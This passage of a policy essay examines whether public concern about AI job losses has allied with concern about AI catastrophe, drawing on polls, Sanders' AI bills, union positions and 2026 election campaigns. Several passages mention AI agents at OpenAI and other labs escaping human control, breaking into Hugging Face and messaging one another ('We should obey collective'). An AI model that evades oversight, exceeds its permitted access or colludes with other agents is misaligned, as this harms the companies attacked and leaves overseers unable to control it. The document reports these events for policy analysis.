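The threat of job losses made people in all five countries more willing to ban an algorithm, even when they knew about its ethical faults. But the prospect of new jobs roughly cancelled the effect. In Germany, people were only about two points more likely to support banning an algorithm that both threatened and created jobs than one that did neither. In Britain, they were about three points less likely.

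Respondents accepted unemployment among people like themselves in exchange for new jobs in society generally, a trade that someone who cared only about their own job shouldn't have made. Ehret also found that the skills people used at work didn't change how they reacted to the economic features. Both results suggest that worry about jobs across society matters more here than self-interest.

Ehret argues that ethical faults vastly outweigh economic benefits. In Germany and Britain, an algorithm with every ethical fault was more likely than average to face a ban even if it created jobs and threatened none, though the British result could be due to chance. But that comparison combined four ethical features and only two economic ones. It is fairer to compare the two economic features with two ethical ones, privacy and discrimination, by adding up their effects:

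- **Germany:** 28 points for jobs, 39 for ethics
- **Britain:** 25 for jobs, 24 for ethics
- **Chile:** 20 for jobs, 6 for ethics
- **China:** 20 for jobs, 13 for ethics
- **India:** 14 for jobs, 10 for ethics

By this measure, ethics clearly mattered more than jobs only in Germany. The differences are rough estimates, because each country had fewer than 200 participants on average, recruited from online panels. The Indian participants were also mostly young, urban and educated men.

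Respondents had to ban one algorithm from every pair, even if they would have allowed both, so the experiment measures only which one they disliked more. None of the seven features was a risk of catastrophe, so the experiment can't show whether people would ban an AI system more readily for threatening jobs or for threatening to escape human control. Adding such a risk as a feature would be a simple way to compare the two worries directly.

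### Safety, governments and treaties

Policies meant to prevent a catastrophe are very popular. In *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll of 1,007 likely American voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. *Great (public) expectations* (Parker, 2025) describes an Ada Lovelace Institute poll of 1,928 adults in Britain, in which 82% supported mandatory safety testing.

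Such wide support must include many people who rarely think about extinction, as it did in Engagious' focus groups. The best evidence that fear matters is still the link Bullock and colleagues found between their broad measure of risk and support for bans.

In Lundgren and Tallberg's conjoint experiment, each respondent chose between two hypothetical proposals nine times, three times each for AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

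People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals aimed at innovation, or about 56% of the time against 44%. That understates how much they preferred safety. In about 43% of pairs, both proposals had the same aim, so neither aim could win. If $p$ is the share who chose safety when the proposals had different aims, then

$$0.56 = 0.43 \times 0.5 + 0.57 \times p$$

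which makes $p$ about 0.6. Three in five is a clear preference, but it is far from the 80% or more who agree with safety measures in ordinary polls. People who saw AI as risky or unpredictable preferred safety more strongly.

It is less clear what respondents meant by safety. The proposals promised "people's safety against AI harms", which in a question about the workplace could include protection from dismissal, so people worried about jobs and people worried about extinction could both have chosen it.

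The preferences for government over company rules and for international over national rules were only about a quarter as large, and they depended on how people would use the AI. Respondents had no clear preference between government and company rules for the workplace, but preferred government rules for policing and warfare. Their preference for international over national rules was largest for warfare.

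Of the three uses, the workplace is closest to worry about jobs, and warfare, where people fear that humans will lose control of weapons, is closest to worry about catastrophe. The results might therefore mean that people want stronger public authority for catastrophic risks than for risks to jobs, although that wouldn't explain why they also preferred government in policing, which isn't mainly about either worry. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest a simpler reason, that companies seem a natural choice to make workplace rules because they already run most workplaces.

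People in Britain, Germany, India, Brazil and South Africa preferred international rules, while Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national rules. These results are discouraging for anyone who wants an international pause, because the United States and China lead the development of AI and a pause without them would achieve little. However, respondents were choosing where rules should apply, and someone who generally prefers national rules might still support a treaty against a danger that no country could handle alone.

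### Who would have to pay

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) asked about both kinds of policy in one survey. In April 2026, 2,000 members of the British public, 1,000 university students and 506 employers chose between pairs of statements. The table gives the share who chose each policy, then the share who chose the alternative.

| Policy, and the alternative | Public | Students | Employers |
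|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate AI companies closely, even if development slows; or let them develop AI as fast as possible | 66%, 13% | 63%, 27% | 66%, 29% |
| Protect jobs and conditions, even if firms adopt AI more slowly; or encourage adoption | 53%, 22% | 50%, 39% | 48%, 47% |
| Guarantee retraining and support for displaced workers; or leave skills to individuals | 53%, 27% | 56%, 33% | 51%, 43% |
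| Tax companies that replace workers, to fund retraining; or add no extra taxes | 53%, 21% | 55%, 33% | 49%, 43% |

Employers supported regulating AI companies as strongly as the public did, but they split almost evenly on protecting jobs, probably because they would have to pay for job protection, while AI companies would pay for the regulation. A group that wants mandatory model testing might therefore win employers' support but lose it if the same bill also limited layoffs.

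The college's press release said that majorities in every group backed the tax, but support among employers was 49%. The sample was small enough that even the six-point lead of supporters over opponents among employers could easily be due to chance.

Workers don't appear in the table because their answers were almost the same as the public's. They were no more likely than the public to choose job protection (52% did), although it would protect them. This fits the other evidence that fear for one's own job has little to do with support for these policies.

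Worry about jobs was also more common than support for any of the job policies. In the same survey, 69% of the public worried about the economic impact of AI job losses, so at least 16% of the public were worried but did not choose to protect jobs. Some of them may have been unsure, since a quarter of the public answered "don't know".

The question about regulating AI companies was about minimising "unintended harm", which could mean anything from mass unemployment to a rogue system. The higher support for regulating these companies therefore isn't evidence that people care more about catastrophe than about jobs.

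Measured support also depends on how pollsters ask the question. In the Ada Lovelace Institute's poll a few months earlier, 89% of British adults agreed that companies shouldn't roll out AI products until they are proven safe, even if this slows things down. King's College London found 66% support for a similar idea when it offered respondents an alternative. The questions weren't identical, but much of the difference probably arises because people easily agree with a statement about safety when they aren't given a case against it.

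In King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026), Elena Simperl, who directs the college's AI institute, said that "the British public isn't asking us to slow down on AI". She has a point, because people who accept slower development in exchange for regulation may not want it for its own sake. But she also said that people want more AI tools, even though 48% of the public would rather avoid AI. Bobby Duffy, who directs the college's policy institute, concluded from the same survey that the public wants to move more carefully.

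### Policies that both groups might support

**A slowdown** is the most obvious demand the two groups share, but the King's College London questions describe two kinds. People who want to protect jobs would have companies adopt AI more slowly, while people who want AI companies closely regulated would accept slower development. Leicht objects to a broad coalition for a pause because a law that delayed only adoption or only development would leave one group's main worry unaddressed.

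A law that slowed both AI training and layoffs should satisfy people worried about jobs and people worried about catastrophe, but it would give employers and AI companies reasons to oppose it. Researchers could find out how many supporters would accept a law that did only one of these by showing people hypothetical laws that pause training, limit layoffs, do both or do neither. If people worried about jobs chose the training pause over no law, the coalition could survive a compromise. If they were indifferent, Leicht would be right.

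**An independent regulator** should be easier to agree on, because one authority can do several jobs. It could employ labour inspectors to check how firms use AI to hire and dismiss people, and engineers to test whether a model can copy itself or break into other computers. The idea is popular well beyond the countries in SCOaPP-11 that support it least. In MediaPost's *Poll* (2026), 74% of American voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. In each European country YouGov surveyed, between 55% and 73% of people put effective regulation ahead of free development, even if regulation slowed AI down.

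Supporters of a bipartisan agency might still disagree about who should run it. Navigator Research found that Americans trusted independent experts from outside government and the industry most, and the AP-NORC poll in Fortune found little confidence in either party to manage AI. A bipartisan agency would still be a government agency, so lawmakers would need to define "independent" before writing the law.

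The regulator's powers would matter even more. Parker argues that making AI "safe before sale" would give people the confidence to use it, and reports that 72% of respondents in a 2024 survey said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. That confidence is a reason for people who fear being replaced to worry, because an employer who hesitated to give an unreliable system a clerk's work might go ahead once a regulator had certified it. A regulator that only tested models could therefore make job losses come sooner. To satisfy both groups, it would also need some power over how employers use the models that pass.

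**Company liability** would probably need two laws, one for job loss and one for catastrophe. Replacing an employee with cheaper software is usually legal, so the employee could not claim compensation unless a new law allowed it. If employers had to pay the workers they replaced, liability would work much like a tax on automation. Such a law would do little about a dangerous model that had not replaced any workers.

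Liability works poorly for catastrophes because a company that caused millions of deaths would go bankrupt long before it had paid for them, and an extinction would leave nobody to compensate. A useful law would therefore have to punish companies for near misses, such as the attack on Hugging Face, or make them buy insurance before training a risky system. McCoy might support both laws because they make executives answerable, but it is only an assumption that either worry leads ordinary people to want them.

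**Limits on data centres** could affect both harms, because companies need computing power to train models and to run them. If computing power were scarcer, training would cost more, and so would using AI in place of staff. But each company would decide how to divide its computing power between the two. It could stop offering cheap services to employers and do more training instead, which would please workers but alarm people who fear losing control of AI, or it could do the reverse.

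There is little evidence that either worry leads people to want these limits. Bullock and colleagues asked about one such limit, but included it only in their average for bans. Local opponents of a data centre may care more about electricity and water than about either worry, and a data centre that one town rejects may be built in the next. A national cap on computing for AI would do more about both job loss and catastrophe, but it would be harder to pass because people who only wanted to stop one building would have no particular reason to support it.

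## Whether an alliance over jobs has produced safety rules

Unions and AI safety groups have supported some of the same American bills since 2024. California's governor vetoed the first important one, and Congress hasn't passed any of the others. Campaigns against AI companies did much better in the November 2026 elections, although it is hard to tell what worried their voters.

### The actors' union and SB 1047

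In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that was meant to prevent AI catastrophes but did nothing to protect jobs. It would have required developers of advanced models to take safety measures, and could have made them liable for harm from models they directly controlled, according to MLex's *California AI safety bill should be signed* (2024).

Safety advocates still won the support of a union with its own reasons to fear AI. The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024) published letters in which SAG-AFTRA and two women's groups urged Governor Gavin Newsom to sign the bill. More than 120 actors and producers, including J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, sent their own letter, according to the National Organization for Women's *Hollywood A-listers are joining the fight over a California AI bill*. Their letter presented the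 bill as protection for everyone, not just artists.

SAG-AFTRA was also lobbying for AB 2602, a bill about its members' work. Its chief negotiator called the bill a top legislative priority in the Los Angeles Times' *SAG-AFTRA celebrates passage of California AI bill regulating use of digital replicas* (2024). The bill restricted contracts that let a company use a digital copy of a performer's voice or likeness, particularly if the performer agreed without a lawyer or union representative.

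Newsom signed the bill the union cared most about, as SAG-AFTRA reported, but vetoed SB 1047, the safety advocates' top priority. OpenAI, Google and Meta had all opposed SB 1047, so it was always going to be harder to get signed. The veto therefore doesn't show that the union's support was useless, and there is no sign that the support did any harm.

The case is weak evidence against the fear that concern about jobs will crowd out safety, because SB 1047 reached the governor without any job provisions and SAG-AFTRA supported it anyway. But a letter of support takes a union very little effort, and we don't know whether SAG-AFTRA would have given up any part of AB 2602 to save SB 1047.

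A year later Newsom signed a milder safety law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Hollywood's letters may have helped keep attention on the issue. But SB 53 also followed a report by experts whom Newsom had asked for advice after the veto, and that report is closer to the quiet expert work Leicht recommends than the letters were.

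### Three bills from Bernie Sanders

Bernie Sanders had campaigned for workers and against billionaires for decades before he took up AI. In September 2026 he became the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He put forward three AI bills that year, each with a different balance between jobs and safety.

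| Bill | On jobs and money | On control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Data centre moratorium, March | Prevent job displacement, share AI companies' wealth, create union jobs | Federal approval of AI products before release |
| Sovereign wealth fund, June | Public owns half of the largest AI companies | Only what the public's half share would allow |
| Superintelligence ban, September | Nothing | Ban superintelligence, pause other advanced AI until rules exist, approve systems before deployment |

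The March bill, Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, is the clearest attempt to combine the two worries. It would ban building or upgrading AI data centres until Congress passed laws meeting a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium. One condition is that federal officials approve AI products before release, so that they don't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Another is that Congress prevents job displacement and shares AI companies' wealth. Five more concern the data centres themselves, including electricity bills, the climate and local consent.

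The bill's conditions for ending the moratorium include safety, but the safety condition is weak. It applies to products before release, so a company could train a dangerous model in an existing data centre and use it only internally, as OpenAI did with the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The bill also sets no standard for what counts as safe, so a later Congress could end the moratorium after a very lenient review. The ban on construction might do more for safety than this condition, since it would limit how much computing power companies could add.

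The public didn't always hear about the safety half of the bill. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presented the moratorium as a pause in AI development to keep humanity safe. *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*, an Associated Press story by Daly (2026), opened with protections for workers, consumers and the environment. Leicht had predicted that other concerns would crowd out safety in the news. But The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) mentioned both safe AI and shared wealth, and two articles can't show which treatment was more common.

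By September, Sanders was promoting the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which contained nothing about jobs. He proposed it with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would outlaw AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill would also pause other advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules.

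This bill addresses the weakness in the moratorium. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), and the department would monitor systems from then on. The bill would also ban AI with warning signs of superintelligence, such as the ability to deceive humans or modify its own functions. The ban might already cover some existing models. On the day Sanders announced it, OpenAI released Astra, a model that the company's president said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

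The ban would probably also protect many jobs, because an AI that matches people across a broad range of tasks is the kind most able to replace them. A union could support the ban for that reason alone.

Between March and September the safety provisions became much stronger, while the economic ones moved to the wealth fund bill. If concern about jobs had crowded out safety, the opposite would have happened. The safety provisions most likely grew stronger because of the summer's incidents. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* justified the bill by pointing to AI systems at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that had escaped human control and hacked other companies. It quoted messages between OpenAI's agents, including "We should obey collective".

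If separate bills address job loss and catastrophe, Congress could tax AI companies and do nothing about superintelligence, or the reverse. Supporters of whichever bill passed would then have less reason to keep fighting for the other.

The ban had a new mix of allies. Employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to an Associated Press story by Cappelletti (2026), *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, and Sanders attended a conference on AI with Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. But the head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, only gave Sanders and Casar credit and asked for "a more measured approach". Sterri and Skjelbred expected unions and safety advocates to disagree over policies that soften automation. Here the disagreement was about how far to go on safety, and Sanders, who is known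 for defending workers, wanted to go further than the safety group.

Cappelletti thought the ban was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Trump opposes a slowdown and could veto the ban.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a more modest combination of the two concerns in September 2025. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems before deployment for dangers including loss of control and harm to labour markets. This is close to what Trippenbach and colleagues hope for, since one testing programme would address both worries. The bill would make sense without a mass movement, though, and it hasn't passed either.

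### Unions on both sides of the data centre

Union leaders joined Sanders in April 2026, partly to press Congress for the data centre moratorium. Axios reported that Shawn Fain of the United Auto Workers wanted a fair share of the profits and had been pressing for a 32-hour week, and that Sean O'Brien of the Teamsters, who has grown closer to Trump, had called for a safety driver in every robotaxi. It also reported that Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO union federation, called a race without guardrails "reckless and dangerous".

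Randi Weingarten, who leads the American Federation of Teachers, came closest to voicing the safety advocates' worry when she asked the government to make sure that people, not robots or chatbots, are in charge of society. Her request suits a coalition because it is vague enough to cover goals as different as keeping teachers in classrooms and preventing an AI takeover. None of the reported demands was for testing AI models.

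Unions disagree about the moratorium. Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* reports that construction workers who build data centres are increasingly at odds with white-collar workers who oppose the projects. Under a moratorium, the building trades would lose work immediately, while office workers might gain some protection later. Sanders's bill is meant to satisfy both groups by requiring union jobs with good wages on any data centre built after the moratorium, but that does little for an electrician who needs work now.

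According to the article, construction unions have an opportunity because AI companies need them and public hostility to AI strengthens the unions' bargaining position. They could demand safety, job protection and a share of the profits. But a union that wins these demands will then build the data centre. People who fear extinction would gain little unless "safety" included limits on what the company trained there, and construction workers have no obvious reason to hold out for such limits.

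The teachers' union has gone beyond signing declarations and given money to Guardrails Alliance, a campaign fund also supported by AI company employees and a professors' association, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The fund is an alliance between organised labour and people inside the industry. Its stated aim is to make the AI industry's money politically toxic, which is closer to McCoy's argument about unaccountable executives than to an argument about jobs or extinction.

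### From 300 marchers to 40 local victories

About 300 people joined PauseAI's London march in February 2026. PauseAI marched as part of a coalition, so the turnout wasn't a pure test of the extinction message, and the broader coalition hadn't yet drawn a large crowd. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026) summarised the coalition's demands as binding citizens' assemblies on AI, stronger safeguards and a global pause in frontier research. In April, the British think tank IPPR (2026) described a growing anti-AI coalition, with protests over extreme risks alongside disputes about copyright and children's safety.

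Fear of extinction may not be the only reason these protests are small. Transformer reported that Holly Elmore of PauseAI US thinks people who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". The demands can also be hard to shout. One demand at the San Francisco protest in March was that AI companies should commit to a pause if everyone else does.

Opponents of data centres have had far more success. In July 2026 New York's governor imposed the first statewide moratorium. Weeks later the Republican governor of Texas, who had long recruited data centres, paused new connections to the grid until an audit was complete. In November voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures across 10 states. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio, and the industry's one win was in Harwood, North Dakota. *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella,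 2026) puts the figure at 46 of 47.

Comparing millions of voters with 300 marchers would be unfair, since most of the voters were going to the polls anyway. The figure of 40 out of 41 also probably overstates how the average town would vote, because a town usually holds a vote on data centres because somebody has proposed one or residents have already organised against it. Still, Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose building AI data centres in their area, Giella reported.

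The new rules restrict data centres and have little to do with controlling AI. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Edgewater in Florida put a ban on data centres in its city charter, and that Perry in Ohio restricted operators that want tax breaks. Towns can refuse planning permission, although they have no means of testing AI models. Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned growth in American data centre capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). If that happened, local campaigns would have slowed AI more than any safety law has, even if few of their supporters had meant to.

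### What the voters were worried about

Electricity bills were a proven campaign issue before 2026. Abigail Spanberger won the 2025 race for governor of Virginia after linking high bills to data centres and promising to make the centres "pay their fair share", according to GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms*. Environmental concern was also rising. In a poll reported by Cappelletti, 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental impact, up from 41% a year earlier.

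The timing also suggests that fear of losing control wasn't the main cause of opposition to data centres. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% in March 2026 to 61% in July in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's polls, which Jacobin cites. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face that July, and most people in Engagious' groups still hadn't heard of it in August. Job-loss anxiety fits the timing better, but it had been rising for a year, and there is no evidence that the people who feared for jobs were the ones who turned against data centres.

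These figures don't rule out either worry as a contributing cause. Someone might object to a noisy building more strongly because of what companies plan to do inside it. Researchers could test this by asking residents about two imaginary projects with the same noise, water use and electricity demand, one for AI and the other for an ordinary use such as storing hospital records. If people opposed the AI project much more, their fears about AI would be part of the reason.

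Estimates of how much AI mattered in the midterms as a whole depend heavily on the question pollsters asked. The table compares two polls from *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an NBC exit poll from Gage, and Navigator's October figure.

| What people were asked | Share naming AI |
|---|---|
| Most important issue in deciding their vote, in their own words (*New York Times*/Siena) | Under 0.5% |
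| Most important problem facing the United States (Reuters/Ipsos) | 3% |
| Five issues for the president and Congress to focus on (Navigator) | 21% |
| Whether AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote (NBC) | 56% |

These results can all be right. Hardly anyone votes mainly on AI, but more than half of voters will say it mattered if a pollster asks about it. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres, so someone angry about a local data centre and someone afraid of superintelligence would have given the same answer.

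Campaigns thought the subject was worth spending money on. The Democratic Party's guidance for advertisers mentioned AI and data centres in almost half of the key House battlegrounds. The party's favourite attack was on Republicans who had backed $80 billion in tax breaks for data centre developers, which is an argument about unfairness and corruption. Hashim and colleagues concluded that AI fed into broader worries about corruption, job loss and electricity bills.

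The campaign did include warnings about extinction. An advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano saying that AI might cause it. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called for a ban on superintelligent AI and described the issue as "the existential crisis of our time". His Republican opponent, Mike Rogers, lost despite about $1 million from a pro-AI group. The warning evidently didn't stop El-Sayed from winning, but one result can't show that it gained him votes.

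### The campaign funds

By Gage's count, funds that wanted stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million on the midterms, against $27.9 million from the industry's side, although Leading the Future's reported $75 million had looked overwhelming in the spring. In October, Hashim and Irwin attributed much of Leading the Future's trouble to the summer's rogue AI incidents, which had made its opposition to regulation very hard to defend.

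| Campaign fund | Main backers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | Anthropic and its staff | All four Democrats named by Gage won, and one of five Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees, teachers' and professors' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Democratic strategists and donors | All six candidates it opposed lost |
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists and OpenAI's president | Lost all three competitive general-election races it entered |

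Hashim judged that the safety funds "won big", but their results look less impressive beside the Democratic landslide, in which the party gained more than 40 House seats. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together could claim the defeat of ten candidates they opposed (11 if Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom both opposed, is counted twice). Nine of the ten were Republicans. The other was Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, whose defeat a Democratic wave can't easily explain.

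Public First supported candidates from both parties, which allows a rough test of whether its money and message decided races. Its candidates mostly won or lost with their party, and its Republicans did worse than would be expected if its support had been decisive. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and ran for a San Francisco seat that no Republican was likely to take.

The industry had also beaten a safety advocate earlier in the year, but it gained very little. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who lost a race for a New York House seat to Micah Lasher. Lasher then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies.

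These funds are not an alliance over jobs. The largest depended on an AI company, so it is closer to Leicht's second option, working with the companies that build AI. Its fund for Democrats is called Jobs and Democracy, so even donors mainly concerned about catastrophic risk seem to have thought that jobs would sound better than catastrophe. Only Guardrails Alliance had union money, and it campaigned against the industry's influence.

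Sources disagree about whether AI won the Democrats any seats. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) and The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* both attribute part of the party's success to anger or anxiety about AI. Hashim thinks AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures. Hashim's view fits the polls better, at least nationally.

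### Did jobs crowd out safety?

Concern about jobs didn't displace safety from SB 1047, the moratorium or the superintelligence ban. Data centres are more likely than any other issue to have drawn attention away from loss of control in 2026. They dominated the ballot measures and much of the Democrats' advertising, and the resulting rules don't require anyone to test a model. However, Leicht's prediction has not yet been tested, because there have been no mass layoffs.

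Attention to data centres may also have helped safety advocates. Politicians who had learned that voters disliked AI companies were probably quicker to respond when those companies lost control of their agents. Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 two years earlier, signed an order in September 2026 to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Several other possible presidential candidates published AI plans within weeks. No one can say how much of this came from the incidents and how much from two years of public anger.

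### Did anyone come to fear extinction?

Sanders is the best example of someone who started with workers and came to fear extinction. Giella reports that in a Senate speech after the midterms, he listed jobs, privacy, democracy and children's wellbeing among the dangers of AI, but said he was "increasingly terrified" of AI becoming smarter than humans. Sherman's side roads are meant to lead people from concerns such as jobs to this fear.

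It isn't clear that Sanders came to worry about catastrophe indirectly, through another issue. Transformer reported that he met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026, a month before he announced the moratorium. In the speech, he relied on quotations from AI researchers and executives. Soares would say that somebody told Sanders plainly about the danger and he believed it. His long quarrel with billionaires may have made him more willing to listen, in which case both explanations are partly right.

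The views of a senator with access to leading researchers are also poor evidence of what a union member or a data centre protester will come to believe. PauseAI's organiser stopped trying to recruit people through other causes after a few failed attempts, and none of the 2026 campaigns provides better evidence. Guardrails Alliance could collect some by surveying the many thousands of teachers its union donors represent, once now and once in a year. This would show whether working alongside AI company employees had changed what the teachers fear.

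### Can safety rules survive the bargaining?

Legislators tend to drop provisions late, when they are trading votes, and only SB 1047 has got that far. Wiener softened it in its final weeks, mainly after objections from Anthropic, so the pressure on the text came from an AI company, not a union. No bill that combines jobs and safety has reached that stage, so there are no cases yet of a broad alliance having to choose which demands to drop.

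An alliance over jobs may produce safety rules in the next Congress. Hashim expects Congress to pass tough safety standards early in 2027, including mandatory testing and federal approval of the most powerful models, and thinks a data centre moratorium or strict liability for developers might also be possible. If Democratic leaders offered the unions retraining money and the towns a veto over data centres in return for weaker testing, their response would show how much these allies of safety advocates care about testing.
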